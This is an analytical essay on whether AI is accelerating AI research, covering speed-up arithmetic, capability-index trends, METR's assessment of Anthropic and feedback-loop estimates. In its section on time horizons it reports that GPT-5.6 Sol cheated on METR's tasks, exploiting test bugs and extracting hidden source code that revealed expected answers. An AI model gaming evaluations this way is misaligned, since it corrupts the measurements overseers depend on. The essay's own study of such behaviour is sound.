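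Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research quality more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

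The original authors know the questions better than almost anyone, and the agents could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had published them. But the authors may judge an approach that differs from their own harshly, and two papers are far too few to establish a success rate. If experts would accept half of all such attempts, they would still reject both papers a quarter of the time. More capable models have also come out since. The study adds a judgement from outside the companies, and it fits the pattern in the companies' own data, in which agents are better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth concluding.

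### Why a tenfold gain can shrink to 1.56

One Anthropic employee says that people now come up with ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. This doesn't make research as a whole ten times faster, because the remaining work takes as long as before.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 40 are coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 4 hours, and the other 60 hours don't change. The project now takes 64 hours, so it goes 100 / 64, or 1.56, times faster. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

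*overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)*

Here *f* is the share of the original work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, making it only 1.67 times faster.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share is 10 times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
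| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The formula helps check large claims. For a tenfold gain on part of the work to produce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, that part must have been about 83% of the original work. This is possible for an engineer who used to write code all day, but harder to believe for a researcher who spends much of the week in meetings or waiting for a training run.

The remaining work can also grow. If 10 of the 60 unchanged hours were spent reviewing code, and the extra code doubles that time, the project takes 74 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.35. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

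The companies reasonably reply that people turn their attention to a bottleneck, and that AI may be able to relieve it too. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. When the company ran this check on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its claude.ai service. Anthropic also argues that choosing research directions is only a small percentage of the work, and that most progress comes from patiently scaling things up and fixing what breaks. If people kept 5% of the work and AI made the rest ten times faster, the whole would go almost seven times faster.

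That argument measures the 5% in hours, which may be a poor guide to its importance. A wrong choice of direction can waste all the work that follows, even if agents do that work ten times faster. Faster agents also don't shorten the time an experiment takes to run on the chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

### Better models

The final question is whether the models themselves are improving faster. Alongside its self-improvement tests, OpenAI reports an index, the OECI, which is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. TechRadar reports that the OECI combines public benchmarks with tests OpenAI developed. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the OECI since August 2025, while Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024.

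The difference is small, and the two figures cover different periods and benchmarks. OpenAI both builds the models and chooses the tests, and recomputing the index would require the company's tests and each model's scores on them. The index also doesn't separate the agents' contribution from that of extra chips.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes instead measuring how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. OpenAI has used this measure for years. On its main evaluation data, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot of the company's code, log-perplexity (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

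This number does not depend on which tasks people choose to delegate, and no AI judge is involved. But a company could lower it by training on more code without improving other abilities equally. The number also leaves out improvements from the later stages of training, and it is difficult to compare between laboratories because they divide text into tokens differently.

Perplexity can't separate AI's contribution from other causes either. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has estimated that AI caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. But making that estimate requires evidence about money, staff and computing power, which these activity measures don't include.

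## Whether capability is growing faster

Any claim that AI is speeding up its own development first requires evidence that progress has sped up. Public measurements show one clear speed-up, in 2024. It is harder to tell whether another has followed, partly because the newest models can complete nearly all the tasks in some tests.

To detect an acceleration, researchers choose a scale, fit a trend to past results and test whether the trend bends. They then check whether the bend remains when they use different dates or models. Each of these choices can create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one.

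### One step on three scales

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, and Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, this increase was larger than all previous progress combined, but it was only a little more than one doubling, compared with about six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5, which scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.

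The last two scales give similar pictures because 5 ECI points have corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Suppose we define capability as an exponential of the index:

*capability = 2^(ECI / 5)*

If we define capability as an exponential function of the ECI, a straight line on the index shows exponential growth. Under one such definition, 14 points a year means that capability grows about sevenfold every year. If we define capability as the index itself, the same line shows growth by a constant amount. A claim that capability is growing faster therefore means little until someone ties the unit of capability to something outside the test.

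Human working time and money are both meaningful units, but growth measured in one may not match growth measured in the other. When a model's horizon rises from 5 hours to 12, a company with many ten-hour jobs may gain a lot, while one with mostly one-hour jobs may gain little. Elo ratings also have a meaningful unit, the chance of winning, but the essay *General capability* notes that they only describe how well a system does against others.

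For a compounding claim, doublings are the natural unit, because ordinary exponential growth has a constant doubling time.

### Testing for a bend

A curve that can bend will always fit past results at least as well as a straight line, even if the bend only reflects noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tests curves on results that were not used to fit them. It fits eight curves to the early part of the record, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It then measures how far each curve's predictions are from the results of the following six months, adds one more result to the record, and repeats the test.

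They also prepared the data in four ways. One of these filled in the days between record-setting models, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. They then dropped some of the data to see whether a different curve would fit best.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures tested: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines predicted these three best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the data don't determine the exact path of growth.

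The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

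### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI first looked for a single change in the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found one in April 2024, when the rate rose by about 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. In a later analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

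The April date is odd, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A jump between the two lines may explain it. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. If we extend it backwards, it meets the older line in early February 2024. A method that looks for a bend but doesn't allow a jump would therefore put the bend several months too early. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which assumes a single breakpoint when a real acceleration might be more gradual.

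By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been. The original jump accounts for 4.7 of those points and the steeper slope for the other 13.5.

We need at least one more period to distinguish a one-time change in pace from a pace that keeps rising, so the table divides the reasoning era at GPT-5. It uses the ECI scores of the models named, and the last row uses the score of 167 that Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

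| Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5, September 2024 to August 2025 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, August 2025 to June 2026 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, August 2025 to September 2026 | 15.8 |

The pace more than doubled once and has since been roughly steady. Astra's score was close to the 165.3 that Epoch AI's trend line predicted for its release date, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171. Epoch AI had fitted the line to models released up to June. These figures support Naam's (2026) argument in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that there is no sign of runaway acceleration.

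Progress may have been less steady than it appears in the table. If the second row started with o1 instead of o1-mini, which came out three months earlier, its rate would be 11.5 points a year, and progress would appear to have sped up by 30% after GPT-5. Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of about 159 to 166, so the rate in the third row could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year.

*General capability* raises the more basic possibility that the 2024 bends in the ECI and the time horizon are a shared artefact of measurement, because people design benchmarks around what current models can and cannot do. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Settling the point would require a measure that nobody designed with language models in mind, such as the cost of finishing ordinary jobs.

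### Doubling times and the choice of window

METR's time horizons show a larger acceleration than the ECI, but its size depends on the start date. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. A doubling time converts into yearly growth as follows:

*yearly growth factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)*

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
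|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Based on the same table, the time horizon would be expected to grow about 13-fold in two years if the trend is measured from 2019, or about 300-fold if it is measured from 2024.

Trends that start later have shorter doubling times, as they would if progress were accelerating, but part of the difference comes from a change in the tasks. When METR changed them, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. METR considers the new set of tasks better, but thinks its difficulty is distributed slightly differently. The row for 2019 still uses the old tasks for the three earliest models.

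A one-time jump can also look like faster growth. Suppose an index gains 6 points every year, plus an extra 5 points in a single jump halfway through a two-year window. Over that window it gains 17 points, or 8.5 a year. An analyst would report that progress had become 42% faster, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump.

The arrival of reasoning models falls inside METR's 2024 window, so the 89-day doubling time (about 17-fold growth a year) may partly reflect such a jump. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* recalculates METR's trend from o1-preview onwards, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%, and reports a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the success rates differ, but we would expect a slower rate if the jump had inflated the 17-fold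 figure. When Epoch AI fitted a trend with one change in slope to METR's data, it found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

There is still good evidence for some acceleration. With the new tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, entirely below the 196-day doubling time for the full series. The more extreme claim, that capability now grows 17-fold a year, depends on a short period, relatively few models and the particular tasks METR chose.

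### When models outgrow the tasks

The newest time horizons are much less reliable than the older ones. METR's new set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks would take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

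Lee reports a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, was eight weeks older and had a horizon of about 6 hours. At METR's slowest trend, a doubling every 196 days, Opus 4.6 should have reached about 7 hours, and at its fastest, a doubling every 89 days, about 9. Both values are well inside the interval, so this measurement can't distinguish the two trends. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may have been a statistical artefact.

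Cheating made the next result even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Sol's time horizon is anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats the attempts in which the model cheated, The Decoder reports. That is a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Progress would seem to have stalled if the lower figure were right, because Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, whereas 270 hours would be a very large jump. METR considers none of these values a reliable measure of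 Sol's ability, and adds that the wording of the test's prompts may affect how often a model cheats.

METR's tracker also has gaps, because METR measures some models late and skips others. Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks in their November 2026 revision and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Exponential improvement is impressive, but it doesn't by itself show a further acceleration.

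In the same revision, METR tested models' judgement by asking them to design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. A horizon measured on software tasks can therefore keep doubling while other skills needed for AI research improve more slowly.

### The jump in cyber tests

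The clearest sign of a later step comes from cybersecurity. AISI estimates time horizons on tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. It uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI had few models, especially for the earlier estimate, so each new result could move the trend, and the drop doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed in three months. The February estimate was fairly stable, though, since leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

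Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 also exceeded the trends, and because it comes from a different company, a fluke is less likely. AISI still can't tell whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

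AISI also can't tell from its tasks how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. With it, AISI can calculate one, but the result understates what the models can do.

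AISI's simulated networks provide separate evidence. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and two simulations are too few for a trend. But the result illustrates that a model can improve noticeably between versions with the same name, which a chart of release dates may miss.

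The step seems much smaller outside cybersecurity. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, slightly below the trend for its release date, and its stronger Pro version scored 161.7, slightly above. Either the step was mostly confined to cyber skills, or an index that averages many benchmarks is too coarse to show it.

### How large a second bend would have to be

Public models may also lag behind current capability, because companies use their best systems internally before releasing them. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. But he thinks the unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic, where the measured pace had nearly doubled since October 2025, rule out that explanation.

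An acceleration of that size across the industry might barely be visible on the ECI at first. Epoch AI's trend reaches about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. For a record-setting model released that day to score above the interval, the pace since June 2026 would have to be about 80% faster than before. One such model would still be weak evidence, since a score that high has about a 5% chance of occurring if the pace hasn't changed. Several models in a row above the line would be much more convincing.

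A feedback loop just strong enough to sustain itself would be even harder to detect. In the earlier example with a total elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold rise in efficiency increased the growth rate by only 26%. The ECI data could not reliably distinguish a change that small from no change, so the index's steady trend since late 2024 is strong evidence against an explosive acceleration but only weak evidence against a gradual one.

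## How much of the speed-up is due to AI

When a company's models start to improve faster, AI is only one possible cause. The company has usually also hired people, bought chips and changed its training methods while its researchers were handing more work to agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate these causes. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and judged that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up.

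### What else was growing

Todd calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Revenue pays for staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

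Growth in training computation can explain acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only if the growth rate rises, because the index goes up by roughly the same number of points each time computation doubles. At the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, a company that quadruples its computation every year gains about 9 ECI points a year from doing so.

By the same slope, algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points a year if it triples every year. Together with the 9 points from computation, the total is 16, close to the 14 to 16 points a year that the index has gained since late 2024. To double the pace to 32 points while computation keeps quadrupling, algorithms would have to contribute 23 points instead of 7, so algorithmic progress would have to become more than three times as fast. These are industry-wide estimates, and Anthropic's own mix of computation and algorithmic progress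 may be different.

People can also find a better training method without much help from AI. The ECI's pace doubled in 2024, before coding agents were widely used, and Epoch AI links the doubling to reasoning models. A doubling alone is not a sign that AI is doing the research.

The causes also interact. Suppose a laboratory's pace is 1.0. It would be 1.2 with more chips alone, 1.3 with AI agents alone, and 2.0 with both, because agents achieve much more when they have chips to run on and test their ideas with. An analyst who adds the chips first will credit the agents with 0.8 of the extra 1.0, while one who adds the agents first will credit them with 0.3. Both calculations are correct, so "80% due to AI" and "30% due to AI" can describe the same laboratory.

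### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic asked for the assessment but didn't pay for it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company started the process earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating (reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

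METR's investigators saw far more than any outsider had before. Zvi quotes their list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and records of who had contributed what progress. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Two Anthropic researchers collected data and did analysis for the project, so METR depended partly on the company for its evidence.

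The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that the recent scores include unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, which included fewer of these models, was about 1.7 times.

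METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval suggests. METR puts the speed-up at about twofold relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The interval accounts for noise around a chosen trend but not for uncertainty about which trend to choose. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

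The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor baseline for it. The public data don't show which explanation is right, and the answer could reduce the estimate from a doubling to something much more modest.

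A one-off gain could also inflate the result. If Anthropic's earlier pace was 15 points a year, 1.9 times that pace is 28.5 points a year. Without a single jump of 5 points, about the size of the one that came with reasoning models, the new pace would be less than 1.6 times the old one. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, just after its comparison begins.

The finding also covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

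METR's result is less likely to be wishful thinking because it seems to have surprised METR's own team, which Zvi says did not expect substantial acceleration. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### A guess of 80%

The 80% figure in press accounts is a guess. METR says in its summary that a "majority" of the current acceleration is probably due to AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the share at perhaps 80% and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

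The public part of the argument relies mainly on ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, which removes the most obvious one. That still leaves hiring, chips for experiments, better data and new methods. METR had figures for several of these, but outsiders can't see how it weighed them. Interviews and surveys fit the idea that AI has doubled the pace of progress. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR finds such answers hard to interpret.

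The size of AI's contribution also depends on whether the causes of the doubling add or multiply. If they add, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. If they multiply, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the other causes account for the remaining factor of about 1.15.

| Total speed-up | AI's factor if contributions add | AI's factor if contributions multiply |
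|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.41 |

Multiplying is probably preferable, because better tools raise the output of every extra researcher. It also gives AI the same factor whether we introduce AI into the old laboratory or remove it from today's. Under addition, introducing AI makes the old laboratory 1.8 times as fast, but removing it from today's cuts the pace from 2 to 1.2, a factor of only 1.67.

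The baseline already included some help from AI, because Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. If AI made research 10% faster on average during that period, its full speed-up compared with no AI would be about 1.74 × 1.1, or 1.9 times.

### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic stated in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A private version of the report, which METR read, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

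METR calculated from the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". I agree, because nobody can measure the speed-up to within a few per cent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration.

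The two sets of estimates are closer than the argument over wording suggests. METR's best guesses imply an AI-caused factor of 1.74 or 1.8, also less than two. If AI's share is 80%, its factor would reach two only with a total speed-up of 2.25 if contributions add, or 2.38 if they multiply. Both totals are well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so its data can't show whether Anthropic's AI-caused factor is above or below two.

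Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a large AI-caused acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

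Readers have little chance of checking any of this. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the investigators thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR concedes, in a text republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, and has promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

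### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Even if AI caused the whole doubling, progress might still depend on a growing supply of staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition for self-sustaining acceleration so that they can put rough numbers into it:

*return to research × capability's effect on research effort × efficiency's effect on capability > 1*

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, which means that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. With these values, the product exceeds 1 only if one extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

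Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The evidence so far suggests a smaller effect. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes the product 0.56.

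Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% per point is probably too high, because staff are likely to have overestimated their uplift. They also pair Opus 4.8's score with an uplift that staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the same uplift is spread over more points, so the gain per point is smaller. Labour is also only one input to research. If its weight is one-third, roughly the share of training costs that one study attributes to researchers' pay, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

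Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues on different grounds that the uplift is more than twofold. He starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person and adjusts for coding being only part of the job. His calculation assumes that today's lines of code are as good and as concise as those from before 2025, which is doubtful, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A twofold uplift is about 4% per point.

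The rate of algorithmic progress is just as uncertain. Estimates for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and one estimate for pre-training at the largest scale is 2.5-fold. The table applies the formula to some of these values, assuming research effort still triples every year. Only the 15% threshold and the 9% underlying the 0.56 come from the paper.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per ECI point | Product with a fourfold uplift | Product with a twofold uplift |
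|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The tenfold estimate combined with the fourfold uplift passes the test, as one corner of the table shows. If both figures are right, the loop can already sustain itself.

But tenfold progress, combined with a fourfold yearly rise in computation and the slope of 6.5, implies a gain of about 24 ECI points a year, far more than the index shows. Lowering the slope to about 4 brings the gain back to 15 points. The threshold is then about 12%, and the fourfold uplift falls short again, with a product of 0.74.

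Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless growth in algorithmic efficiency has sped up in proportion, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

### A doubling from a loop that is too weak

METR's doubling doesn't contradict a product of 0.56. If each gain leads to 0.56 of a further gain, that leads to about 0.31 more, then 0.18, and the total approaches a limit. As long as staff and computation keep growing at their usual rates, the model implies

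*long-run pace = pace without the loop / (1 − s)*

where *s* is the product from the condition. At 0.56, the loop would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast. At 0.28 it would make it 1.4 times as fast. In both cases the pace would then level off, and it would decline if staff and computation stopped growing. Only when *s* reaches 1 does the formula stop giving a finite answer.

An AI-caused speed-up factor of 1.74 implies an *s* of about 0.43, less than half the value required for runaway progress. The true value is higher if much of the feedback has yet to arrive, which is quite possible after one year, and lower if some of the speed-up was a one-time gain. A reader who takes METR's result as proof of runaway progress is therefore also making a claim about how much stronger the loop will get.

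AI's effect on research productivity is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 data points may hide a high value for the latest ones. The self-reports METR collected allow a rough check. A doubling of uplift meets the 15% threshold if the newer internal model scores less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. The scores aren't public, and informal polls are poor evidence, but the value for the most recent data point may already be much higher than 9%.

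METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computation for training and experiments that would stop the loop from strengthening. It saw no evidence of significant ones over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis. For now, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. McCandlish summarizes the findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

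### Naam's sceptical case and Patel's forecast

Ramez Naam's case against an intelligence explosion is strong under this formula. The ECI has risen only about 7% faster since GPT-5 than it did between o1-mini and GPT-5. If AI caused the whole difference and the feedback had taken full effect, *s* would have increased by only about 0.06 from a starting value near zero. Starting the earlier period at o1 raises the difference to 30%, but *s* would still be only about 0.23, far below 1. Naam's estimate that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes also supports his case, since work that people have to check so often can't replace much of their labour.

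The best reply to Naam's flat trend is that the public data leave out unreleased models. If AI assistance improved during the summer of 2026, it would mostly affect models that nobody outside the companies could test by September. This is a good reason not to treat the trend as decisive, but to accept the reply, the public would have to trust a measurement from one company that keeps its key evidence secret.

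Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that AIs will match the best human AI researchers within months depends on the loop changing quickly. If he is right, we can infer little about 2027 from an average over the past two years, because AI would be taking over the parts of research that now limit the gain from faster coding. Benjamin Todd reaches a similar conclusion by extrapolating Anthropic's automation data. According to Zvi, Todd projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

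Extending six months of data that far is risky, because the tasks AI takes over first are probably the easiest. But forecasters have been too cautious before. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. In the model above, Anthropic's doubling means its effective compute is already growing twice as fast.

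A company could measure the disputed quantity, how much extra capability raises research productivity, without waiting for 2027. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of this. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would be hard. If similar teams typically differ in output by about 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference would require roughly 200 teams per model. With models five ECI points apart, the threshold corresponds to about a twofold difference, and eight teams per model would be enough.

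## Whether an advantage grows over rivals and in the economy

Some people who expect AI progress to compound also expect the leading company to pull further ahead with each new system, because having the best system would let it build the next one sooner than its rivals could. This claim concerns the gap between companies, so it could be false even if the whole industry were accelerating.

To test whether a lead compounds, researchers can measure how many months the followers trail the leader at several dates. The gap grows if the lead compounds. If the gap stays at four months for three years, the leader is still ahead, but its lead isn't widening.

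A lead measured in points can grow while the lead in months stays the same. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader, four months later. While both gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the follower is 4.7 points behind. Once both have doubled their pace, it is 9.3 points behind but still only four months. The leader could truthfully say that its lead in capability had doubled, even though the follower still reached every level four months after it did. For the gap in months to grow, the leader must gain something from being first that the follower won't have when it reaches the same level, such as loyal customers or a better model that the leader keeps to itself.

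### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI calculated how long each model led the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch AI counts a change whenever a new model takes the lead, even if the same company made the previous leader. For example, o1 took over from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is well within the margin of error.

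Comparing companies is more useful. The table compares the best public model from OpenAI, which led in the summer of 2025, with the best from any other company at three-month intervals. The scores are from Epoch AI, and the last column converts points into months at 14 points a year.

| Date | OpenAI's best model | Best rival | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Grok 4, 147.1 | 2.5 months |
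| 1 December 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.4 | 2.5 months behind |
| 1 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.6 | About a week |
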